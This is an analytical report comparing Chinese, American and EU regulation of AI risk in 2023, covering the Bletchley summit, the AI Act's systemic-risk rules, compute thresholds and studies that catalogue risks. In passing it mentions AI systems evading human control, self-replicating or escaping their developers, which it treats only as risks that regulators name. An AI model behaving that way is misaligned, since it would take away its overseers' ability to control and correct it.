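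In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the testing agreement as one between "like-minded governments" and companies. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that Wu nevertheless attended the closed meetings of government leaders that day, though the organizers did not publicly acknowledge this at the time.

A small group made practical sense because a good test of whether a model can break into computers or help build a weapon produces information that a hostile state could use. The governments planned to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They could agree with China that misuse was dangerous, but searching together for the most dangerous capabilities would have required much more trust. Keeping the group small also gave some support to China's complaint about exclusive groups.

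### What a signature can show

A government that joins a negotiated declaration accepts its wording in public, but it may not have chosen that wording itself, and joining does not show which of the listed risks it fears most. The Bletchley text was a British draft that imposed no burdens, and it was broad enough for each government to find its own concerns in it. A Chinese official could point to disinformation and national circumstances, an American to biotechnology and hacking, and a European to privacy and human rights.

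Texts that a government wrote alone and duties it imposed at home are better evidence. By that standard, the American signature had the strongest support. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an order requiring reports on models that might help build weapons or evade human control. The EU's negotiators were still discussing rules for such models, although the Commission had asked before the summit for attention to loss of control. China had called for human control in its own initiative, but none of its domestic rules in 2023 required companies to test for catastrophic risks.

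A government may also sign for reasons unrelated to the text. Drexel suggested to Henshall that taking part in discussions on AI safety could give China time to develop its own AI. China also gained a place in talks from which some British politicians had wanted to exclude it. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* includes a broader criticism, that 27 countries may find it easier to unite over vague long-term risks than over election disinformation or copyright. If so, catastrophic risk was prominent at Bletchley partly because it was easy to agree on.

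Still, China's signature makes it hard to argue that Beijing rejected the idea of catastrophic risk from AI, even if it had done little about that risk. China could have refused to sign, as it did with the military declaration, or insisted on deleting "catastrophic", but it accepted both the word and the reference to alignment.

### Biden and Xi, November 15

Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, their first meeting in a year. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results but didn't name any risks it should address. The leaders' promise was not legally binding.

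In the same meeting, Xi objected to American export controls, investment restrictions and sanctions, and said that holding back Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing others from using its advanced technology against its security. Before the meeting, news reports had said the leaders might jointly pledge to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons, but they announced no such pledge. They also set no public agenda or date for the AI talks, which began in Geneva in 2024.

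## The European Union from June to December 2023: rights, product safety and systemic risk

The EU spent the second half of 2023 negotiating a statute, whereas Biden relied on an executive order and the CAC on a departmental rule. The negotiations started from the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which sorted AI systems into tiers by intended use. That scheme had no obvious place for a model with many uses.

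The same language model can fall under different rules depending on its use. If a student uses it to summarize a chapter, that use falls into the bottom tier, where the law adds no duties. If a shop turns it into a customer-service chatbot, customers must be told that they are talking to a machine. If a software company uses it to rank job applicants, the result is a high-risk system that needs risk management, data checks, records and human oversight. The company that trained the model may not know about any of these uses.

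Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* why this did not trouble the Commission in 2021. Its officials expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, and they mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers. They assumed that the maker of a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers, so they asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate". That is reasonable when a small supplier makes a component for a known machine, but it works badly when a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a much larger company's model, because the bank is then responsible for bias in data it has never seen.

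The Council's version of December 2022 had filled only part of the gap, since it still covered only high-risk uses.

### Parliament puts duties on the model

Parliament worked on the law more slowly than the Council. Kutterer points out that this gave members of Parliament time to take account of ChatGPT. They adopted a non-binding negotiating position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

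The members created a new category, the foundation model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data at scale, designs for general output, and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted, the developer of any such model, open-source or not, would have to do the following before releasing it:

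- identify and reduce the risks it can foresee to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain
- check the training data for suitability and bias
- achieve appropriate levels of "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", among other qualities, and have independent experts help to evaluate the model
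- reduce the use of energy and resources
- give companies that build on the model the documents and instructions they need to obey the law
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content, publish a summary of their copyrighted training data, and build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law. The last duty resembles the CAC's rules on forbidden output. It differs mainly in what the law forbids and in requiring that the safeguards respect freedom of expression.

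Parliament's main reason for these duties was to share responsibility more fairly along the chain from developer to user. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law), it wrote that companies using a foundation model lack control over its development, which creates an imbalance of power. It also stated that the new requirements "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

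Two details of Parliament's text go further than that reasoning requires. One is a duty to achieve "corrigibility", which in AI safety research means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Read that way, the duty comes close to a rule against loss of control, but Parliament did not define the word and may have meant only that engineers should be able to fix faults. Parliament also wanted a new AI Office to write guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", keep a record of known ones and report on them every year. A regulator worried only about biased hiring tools would have little reason to track how much computing went into a model. But the requirements would have been the same for all foundation models, however large the training run.

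Most of what Parliament added to the rest of the Act concerned rights. Its members wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, predictive policing based on profiling, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. They also wanted to treat systems meant to sway elections as high-risk. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who led the work on the law, told Fortune (2023) that the targets included mass surveillance with biometric cameras, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. He was concerned more broadly about the democratic process and people's safety and fundamental rights.

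### Discrimination or extinction

On May 30, 2023, several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. European leaders then had to decide how to respond.

The BBC's *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU* reported a June interview with Margrethe Vestager, a senior vice-president of the Commission who was also in charge of competition policy. She thought AI could cause human extinction but that "the likelihood is quite small", and she considered discrimination by AI a greater risk. In the examples given in Daily Friend's *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023), a bank might use AI to decide whether someone can have a mortgage, or a town's social services might use it, and she said people need to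 know that their gender or color does not count against them. The Daily Friend headline overstates her position, since she did not rule out extinction.

Vestager's argument is weak where it relies on probability, because an unlikely harm can still deserve priority if it is large enough. Governments prepare for pandemics for this reason. She could have replied that officials already knew how to reduce discrimination and had a law in hand to do it, while in 2023 nobody knew which rule would prevent extinction.

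Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, rejected the pause in training the most powerful models that an open letter had called for in March. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) wrote that it was "not the time to press the pause button". He compared AI to the car, which gave people freedom and then caused accidents, after which society wrote road safety rules. He thought regulation would help start-ups by giving them legal certainty.

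The Commission's president took the warning more seriously in public. On September 13, von der Leyen (2023) told Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* that Europe should not underestimate "the very real threats". She then read out the warning, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left a narrowing window to guide it.

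Her proposals were milder than the quotation. She set out three pillars:

- **Guardrails:** Europe should adopt the AI Act quickly so that AI would develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", which she called the top priority.
- **Governance:** The world needed a panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that summarizes climate science for governments.
- **Guiding innovation:** Start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models, and companies would commit voluntarily to the Act's principles before it took force.

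None of these measures specifically targeted extinction, although the expert panel might have studied the risk. Von der Leyen also called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world, when no version of it mentioned that risk. Still, she chose to include the extinction statement in the State of the Union address, the Commission's most prominent speech of the year. A quotation about bias would have been easy to find and closer to Vestager's position.

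The two women differed about what the public should hear first, but they did not strictly contradict each other, because von der Leyen did not say how likely she thought extinction was. Neither the interview nor the speech had legal force, so the difference would matter only if it appeared in the law.

### France, Germany and Italy object

In the autumn, the negotiators moved toward a tiered approach. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that they had agreed on stricter controls for the most powerful models, which could endanger public health, safety and human rights. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, then opposed this approach. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that the three countries pressed Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, to change course, and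 that Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest.

In November, Italy, France and Germany set out their case in a two-page discussion paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed the Act but argued that it should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risk lies in how people apply a system. They opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on foundation models or dividing the models into two tiers. Instead of binding duties, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", which combined a code of conduct with a compulsory model card, a document giving a model's size, intended use, limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A European body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU might add some later if developers repeatedly broke the code.

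Competition was a large part of their reasoning, because they wanted European companies to emerge in a market that American ones dominated. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said in a quotation The Decoder took from Reuters that Europe should regulate the technology's uses and not the technology itself "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Critics blamed the paper on lobbying by France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two young developers of foundation models.

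The three governments disliked tiers even though the upper tier would at first have held mostly American companies. According to Brussels Signal, their reason was that if only the big American providers had to follow binding rules, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and buy elsewhere. The governments may also have hoped that their own companies would eventually be large enough for the upper tier.

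Their claim that the risk lies in the application is convincing for Vestager's examples. A model can deprive someone of a mortgage only when a bank uses it to screen borrowers, and the law can hold the bank to account. The claim is much less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A criminal who uses the model will not carry out a conformity assessment, so the developer is the last person in the chain whom the law can usefully address. The paper addressed misuse by calling for codes of conduct to protect models against "abuse", but the governments proposed to leave that protection to developers, with no sanctions at the start.

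Their point about untested norms was stronger, because Parliament had conceded that methods for outside audits of foundation models were "still under development". American officials faced the same difficulty when they decided to ask companies only for test results.

### The agreement of December 8–9

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional political agreement late on December 8, after three days of talks, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced it the next day. The lawyers had not yet finished the text. Kutterer worked out the agreement's contents from a leaked draft that the Spanish negotiators had circulated on December 7.

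| | Parliament, June | Italy, France and Germany, November | Draft deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Main duty | Reduce risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Make a model card available | Document the model; for systemic risk, also evaluate it and reduce the risks |
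| Role of training compute | AI Office tracks large runs | None | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Binding rules, with an AI Office in the Commission to enforce them |

The three governments lost on the main points, since the duties were binding and came in two tiers, but they won some flexibility. Until Europe had a formal standard, developers could use a code of practice to show compliance. The documentation every developer had to keep was much like a detailed model card.

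The Act calls the models in its upper tier general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The December draft defined systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk had to have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach, and involve actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm also had to be able to spread at scale to products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is nearly the Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI.

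The term "systemic risk" was already familiar in Brussels. Economists use it for failures that spread from one bank to the rest. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest online platforms must assess systemic risks such as illegal content and threats to elections. Kutterer thinks this precedent and the prominent public debate about existential risk probably both shaped the deal.

The definitions are circular, as Kutterer observes. A model has systemic risk because it has high-impact capabilities, and a risk is systemic only if it is specific to those capabilities. Bias occurs in small models as well as large ones, so a strict reader could say that it is not specific to the most advanced models and is therefore never systemic. Kutterer compared the definition with the risks that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 and found that testers had already seen most of them in smaller models.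 The ability to help design a weapon, however, may appear only at the frontier. A strict reading would therefore make a definition whose wording covers fundamental rights fit catastrophic risks better than discrimination. The negotiators surely did not intend this, and a recital to the Act names discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk.

### Which models count

Nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly, so the negotiators, like the drafters of Biden's order, used training compute as a proxy. According to Kutterer, they considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. The lowest, about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-3, would have covered many ordinary models. The highest, which was also the threshold in Biden's order, would have covered none of the models then on sale.

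The EU set its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 training operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold covered at least one existing product. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies make them.

A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risks, but its developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risks. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, lets it do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Officials may look at the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the types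 of input and output, test results and the number of users. They presume that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Counting operations is a crude measure, and Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful as smaller models improved. The Commission can partly make up for this by changing the threshold without a new law, or by designating an unusually capable small model if someone identifies it.

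### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose model has systemic risk has four further duties:

- **Evaluation:** It must test the model. *GPAI models*, which excerpts the final Article 55, includes adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming.
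- **Mitigation:** It must assess possible systemic risks at EU level and reduce them.
- **Incident reports:** It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity:** It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, so that thieves cannot simply copy the weights.

The subjects are similar to those in the American order, but the duties are stronger. The order required a company to report any tests it had chosen to run, while the Act requires it to run tests and address the risks it finds. Neither the December draft nor the final Act sets a pass mark. Developers have to show that their measures are adequate. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act's text, they may do this by relying on a code of practice, which the drafters left for later, or by proposing another method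 for the Commission to assess.

In *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission announced that it would bring together developers willing to carry out the Act's main obligations voluntarily before the legal deadlines, as von der Leyen had suggested in September.

### From the December deal to the 2024 law

None of these duties applied yet at the end of 2023. Technical talks continued into the new year, the member states' ambassadors approved a full text on February 2, 2024, and Parliament and the Council formally adopted it that spring. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act was published on July 12, 2024, and entered into force on August 1, with its rules on general-purpose models applying from August 2, 2025.

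Most of the December design survived in the final Act. The most important change was from "and" to "or" in the definition of systemic risk. The draft of December 7 required a significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach *and* foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. In Article 3 of the final Act, the significant effect can come from the model's reach *or* from such harm. Under the draft, a developer might have argued that a dangerous model with few customers posed no systemic risk. The final wording rules out that argument, which matters for catastrophic misuse because a single user could cause the harm.

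The final text also contains procedures that do not appear in Kutterer's account of the draft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. This can be before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. Officials can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gives them serious concern about it, and can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American order gave officials no comparable way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

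### Bletchley's words in a law about rights

Recital 110, which appears with the relevant articles in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, is the clearest evidence that catastrophic risk had entered the Act. Its first examples of systemic risk fit the EU's older concerns: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health, to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

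The next sentence describes what "international approaches" have identified. It starts with risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...", a phrase that appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. It then gives a list that follows the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from CBRN weapons to bias, and includes an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. Kutterer's paraphrase of the December 7 draft already covers misuse, control, weapons, hacking and self-replication, so the negotiators had added this material within about five weeks of the Bletchley summit.

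The recital does not use the word "catastrophic", although the Bletchley signatories had written of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also presents loss of control as something that international discussions had identified, without saying how likely or how serious it is. This could mean that the EU was reluctant to endorse the idea. It could also be ordinary legal drafting, since the EU had joined both the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code and was therefore citing its own commitments.

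A recital does not create duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles, and Article 55 obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored loss of control would struggle to explain why a risk named in the recital did not count. Wording that was not binding at Bletchley thus became a guide to what companies must do under European law.

The negotiators covered the new risks with "systemic risk", a term that EU law already used for social media. They defined it to include both fundamental rights and "society as a whole", and listed bioweapons and bias in the same recital. They did not create a separate tier for catastrophe or rank it above discrimination, so they did not have to choose between Vestager's priorities and the statement von der Leyen had quoted. The official account of the deal kept to the original aims, which eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* summarizes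 as safe AI systems, respect for fundamental rights, and investment and innovation.

### National security, outside the Act and in the economic strategy

The Act addresses weapons and hacking only through its rules for products on the civilian market. According to the Council of the EU, negotiators agreed in December that it would not affect member states' powers over national security or apply to systems used exclusively for military or defense purposes. The exemption in the final Article 2 also covers systems used exclusively for national security, whatever kind of organization uses them, so it can apply to a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

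The AI Act requires a developer to consider whether someone could use its chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but it does not apply to an AI system that a European army builds for the same purpose. This exemption exists largely because the treaties limit the EU's powers, though the governments that wrote it also wanted to keep it broad.

Elsewhere the Commission did treat AI as a security matter. On June 20, 2023, six days after Parliament's vote, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a European Economic Security Strategy, a non-binding policy paper. It covered fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive technology to rivals, and economic coercion by countries on which Europe depends. In a non-binding recommendation of October 3, the Commission listed ten critical technologies and asked the member states to assess the risks of four of them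 by the end of the year: advanced chips, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. Its criteria were how far a technology could transform the economy, whether another country could turn civilian work to military ends, and whether someone could use the technology to violate human rights.

von der Leyen used the same reasoning in her September speech, in a passage well before the one on extinction. She called it "an economic and national security imperative" to keep a European edge in critical technologies, and proposed EU funding for AI, microelectronics and quantum computing. Her example of the danger was China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. She wanted Europe to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off.

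This resembles the American argument for chip controls. In both, the threat is a rival and the remedy is to protect an advantage. The Commission had much less power to act on it, because member states issue export licenses and decide whether to block foreign investments. The October list had no separate entry for frontier models. It placed language processing under AI with cloud computing, data analytics and object recognition, all technologies that a rival might want to acquire.

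## The three positions compared at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, the three governments had reached different stages of regulating AI. China's Interim Measures for generative AI had been in force since August 15 and its ethics review rules since December 1. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, but developers did not have to report anything under it until the Commerce Department required them to, which it had to do by January 28, 2024. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, but neither the European Parliament nor the Council had adopted it. Older European laws already applied, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018.

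The duties in the table come from binding texts or from the version of the AI Act that negotiators had agreed on. "Words" are risks that officials raised only in speeches and non-binding statements.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stability | Duty: keep forbidden content out; assess and register services that can sway opinion. Words: foreign interference in a country's social order | Duty: none for developers. Words: disinformation as a danger to democracy | Duty, agreed: label deepfakes; for the largest models, reduce risks to democratic processes |
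| Security | Duty: no output that endangers national security; act against users who break the law. Words: terrorists, military hegemony | Duty: licenses to export advanced chips; from 2024, reports on who holds model weights and how they guard them. Words: accidents with military AI | Duty, agreed: protect the largest models from theft. Words: keeping an edge in critical technologies |
| Rights | Duty: prevent discrimination; respect privacy and reputation. Words: inequality between people and countries | Duty: agencies must enforce existing law; little new for companies. Words: wrongful arrest, lost health cover | Duty: GDPR limits on the use of personal data. Duty, agreed: banned uses, and checks on high-risk systems |
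| Catastrophic | Duty: ethics review of some highly autonomous systems. Words: human control, a "pause button" | Duty, from 2024: report any tests for biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. Words: attacks that endanger millions | Duty, agreed: test the largest models and reduce systemic risks. Words: extinction |

Each government's most demanding rules covered a different subject. China's covered what chatbots may write, and the EU's covered what companies may do to people with automated systems. The strictest American rules were the export controls on chips, which stopped companies from selling some chips abroad. In all three places, officials' statements about catastrophic risk went further than the requirements they had set so far.

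### Where the fears differed and where only the words did

Chinese, American and European officials had much the same fear about false AI-generated content, that many people would believe it and act on it. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) put "fake and harmful information" in the same list as incitement to subversion, which makes it a matter of public order. Biden's order lists disinformation with fraud, discrimination and bias among several "societal harms", and a recital of the AI Act mentions false content near harm to democratic processes. The remedies differed more than the fear did. A Chinese provider had to remove false content, such as a forged video of a bank run, retrain its model and report to the authorities, while American and European officials relied mostly on labels identifying content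 as AI-generated.

Nothing in the American or European texts treats a real video of an official taking a bribe as a risk. The Chinese measures ban content "harming the nation's image", with no exception for content that is true. Chinese officials were concerned that AI might produce content they wanted to restrict, while American officials were concerned that it might make people afraid to speak. Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register, lists "the chilling of First Amendment rights" among the harms that can follow from the misuse of personal data.

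Chinese and American documents both use the term "national security", but with different meanings. In the Interim Measures, a chatbot's answer can endanger national security. In the American rules, national security depends mainly on who has the chips, computing clusters and model weights. Chinese regulators were also concerned about dependence on foreign technology, but they addressed it in other provisions. Article 6 of the measures encourages the use of "safe and reliable" (again *anquan*) chips and software. TC260's October draft barred companies from building a public service on a foundation model that its developer had not filed with the authorities. That would have made it hard to base a Chinese chatbot on an American model, because American developers had little reason to file their models in Beijing.

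All three governments condemned discrimination and named many of the same grounds for it, such as sex and ethnicity, but they differed over whose use of AI to restrict. The Chinese rules protected people from companies, while the European negotiators also restricted police use of facial recognition, and the White House had drafted rules for federal agencies. Someone rejected by a bank because of a biased model could find some support in any of the three systems, but someone tracked by police with such a model could find it only in Europe and, to a lesser extent, the United States.

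"Control" is the most misleading word in this comparison, because all three could say that they wanted AI under human control, but only the American text described a way of losing it. Biden's executive order addresses models that might permit the "evasion of human control or oversight", which assumes that controls exist and could fail. The Chinese ethics rules require a committee to check whether an algorithm's design is controllable, fair and transparent. The EU borrowed its wording from the Bletchley Declaration.

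The American order also prepared the government to test models for catastrophic capabilities itself. It gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, including models somewhat more capable than those that existed then. No Chinese text from 2023 gave a ministry a similar task. The AI Act left most of the testing to developers, supervised by a new AI Office.

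### Two models under three sets of rules

This comparison uses two imaginary models and assumes that each government's rules apply in full, including the duties that had not yet begun and TC260's draft test. One company trains Model A with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it to the public. Model A gives useful help with pathogens and readily criticizes political leaders. Another company trains Model B with 2 × 10^26 operations, four times as many, and lets only its own staff use it.

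#### China

1. Model A serves the public, so the Interim Measures apply. Its size is irrelevant.
2. Anyone can ask it about politics, so the company almost certainly needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm.
3. The assessment would probably expose the criticism of leaders. No article bans such criticism by name, but an inspector could treat much of it as harm to the nation's image or to social stability. Making the model refuse every political question wouldn't help, because TC260 also limits refusals.
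4. The assessment could easily miss the help with pathogens, which is not among TC260's 31 risks. If someone discovers it later, officials could call it illegal content, and the company would have to stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter.

Model B falls outside the Interim Measures because the public can't use it, but the ethics rules might still apply. The company has to assess whether its research poses ethical risks, which the Ministry of Science and Technology defined broadly enough to include risks to public order. The company's committee then decides whether the project needs outside review. It might, because the list of research that needs outside review includes work on models able to "mobilize public opinion", whether or not they are released. If the project is on the list, two-thirds of the outside experts must approve it. The company then has to register it on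 a national platform within 30 days of approval, and the committee has to review it again at least every six months. If the committee decides that an internal tool can't mobilize public opinion, the requirements for outside review, registration and six-monthly review don't apply.

#### The United States

1. Model A arguably fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it may make it much easier for an amateur to produce a biological weapon.
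2. Until the Commerce Department sets other criteria, however, the reporting duty covers only general models above 10^26 operations. Model A used half that amount, so its developer reports nothing about it.
3. If the developer had signed the July commitments, it would have promised to test Model A for biological risks, provided that the model was more powerful than those on the market that summer. This promise is voluntary.
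4. The criticism of politicians is lawful speech.

If the company had trained Model A mainly on DNA or other biological sequences, the threshold would have been 10^23, and the model would have exceeded it by a factor of 500.

Model B is at twice the general threshold, so its developer must report the training plans, the security around them, who holds the weights and the results of any relevant tests. This applies even though the public never sees the model, because the order has no condition about release. The company probably has to report its computing cluster too.

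#### The European Union

1. Model A used five times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission.
2. It must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. Competent testers would find the help with pathogens.
3. It must then reduce that risk, protect the weights and report serious incidents. If it does too little, the Commission can ask it to restrict or withdraw the model.
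4. The Act has no rule against criticizing politicians. If Model A invents a crime and attributes it to a minister, the minister can turn to national defamation law.

Model B is much larger, but these duties probably don't apply to it. As Chun and colleagues quote it, the Act's definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company that never sells access to its model may not count as placing it on the market. This is uncertain because Recital 97 of the final Act states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. The rules on uses would still apply, so if the company used Model B to rank its own job applicants in Europe, it would have to meet the obligations for high-risk systems.

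The American result is the strangest, because American officials wrote more about biological weapons than the others did, yet Model A, a public chatbot that helped people make them, would have triggered no report. The Americans used compute to predict danger, which fails for a dangerous model that is only moderately large. The European rules covered Model A because their threshold was ten times lower and officials could also designate smaller models. Those rules were weak on Model B, which could be stolen or escape its developer's control without ever reaching a customer.

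### Which real models crossed the lines

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were both over the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, at about 5 × 10^25, the same as Model A. The American start-up Inflection reported roughly 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model. No known model had reached the American threshold of 10^26.

For models whose developers published enough detail, anyone can do the calculation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, one of the strongest Chinese models that anyone could download, had 72 billion parameters and about 3 trillion tokens:

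6 × (72 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24

That is about an eighth of the European threshold and just over one percent of the American one. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, works out to about 8 × 10^23 operations.

The two thresholds are poor measures of how worried each government was. According to Chun and colleagues, the European figure was reportedly a compromise between Parliament and the Commission, which had wanted 10^24 and 10^26. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered Qwen-72B.

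### What happens when researchers count the risks

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at universities including Stanford, Virginia Tech and Berkeley, contains the broadest count of risks across all three jurisdictions. The researchers listed every risk explicitly mentioned in eight government texts and 16 company policies, then grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories.

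The government texts were the GDPR and AI Act for the EU, Biden's order for the United States, and five Chinese documents, including the Interim Measures and the final TC260 requirements. The EU and Chinese texts each covered 23 of the 45 categories. For the American order, the researchers give 20 in one place and 16 in another. They report seven categories shared by all three, but their text lists ten, including discrimination, privacy, automated decisions and misrepresentation. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in the Chinese texts, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as the elderly or disabled appeared only in the European ones.

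The similar totals are a misleading measure of how worried each government was, for two reasons. First, the researchers counted a category once whether officials mentioned it in passing or built a licensing system around it. Second, the European total fell from 23 to 7 when they excluded the AI Act's recitals and counted only risks with mandatory requirements, but they made no similar cut for the other governments. The American total would presumably have fallen sharply too, since most of the executive order consists of instructions to agencies.

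The researchers also get some details wrong. They write that companies above the American order's compute threshold would have to carry out red-teaming, but the order only requires them to report the tests they have done. They also treat harm to workers as a concern unique to the American order, although one of the five Chinese texts in their sample, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, protects the pay and rest of people who get work through an app.

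*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that is less useful for this comparison. The project used a language model to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran it with CSET, warns that most of the documents are American, that many are proposals that never became law, and that the model tended to overstate how much the documents covered.

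#### The American and Chinese documents of 2025's closest study

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which the researchers read in their original languages. Most dated from 2023 or early 2024. The researchers extracted 430 passages, sorted them by risk and by method of governance, and judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" overlap meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that it had important differences, and "weak" that most of it diverged. Two of the researchers rated each topic separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

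| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Bias; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two countries agreed less on what to do. Their agreement was rated "strong" on only two methods of governance: using AI itself to improve safety, and bringing companies, scientists and officials together.

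The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities needs some explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, but also that Chinese organizations tended to treat the subject as forbidden content. A state-linked research institute, for example, put hazardous chemicals in the same part of its 2024 safety test as gambling and pornography. The American order is instead concerned with how much a model adds to what an amateur could already do. Someone testing for that might worry about a series of harmless-looking answers that together amount to a usable plan, while someone testing for forbidden content looks for individual bad sentences.

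They also found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI replicating itself and evading human control, but far more discussion of both in the American documents. Part of the Chinese evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the clause that TC260 added in February 2024, so the overlap at the end of 2023 was weaker than the rating suggests.

The study also can't show that the two governments agreed, because it largely compares the American government with Chinese industry. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48 percent), while the state and the Party supplied only 82 (34 percent). The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85 percent). This sample is reasonable for the study's purpose, which was to find subjects that the two countries could usefully discuss.

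The finding on privacy also conflicts with *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, which lists privacy among the risks that all three governments share. Both can be right, because all three governments' texts can mention a risk that their officials understand differently. But Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they left out China's Personal Information Protection Law, the most obvious place to look for the Chinese government's view of privacy.

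#### A collection of warnings

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by politicians, officials, professors and company experts about the most extreme dangers of AI, such as systems that escape human control or help create new weapons. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and followed a similar procedure for the United States. They concluded that people in both countries recognized these dangers and described them in similar terms.

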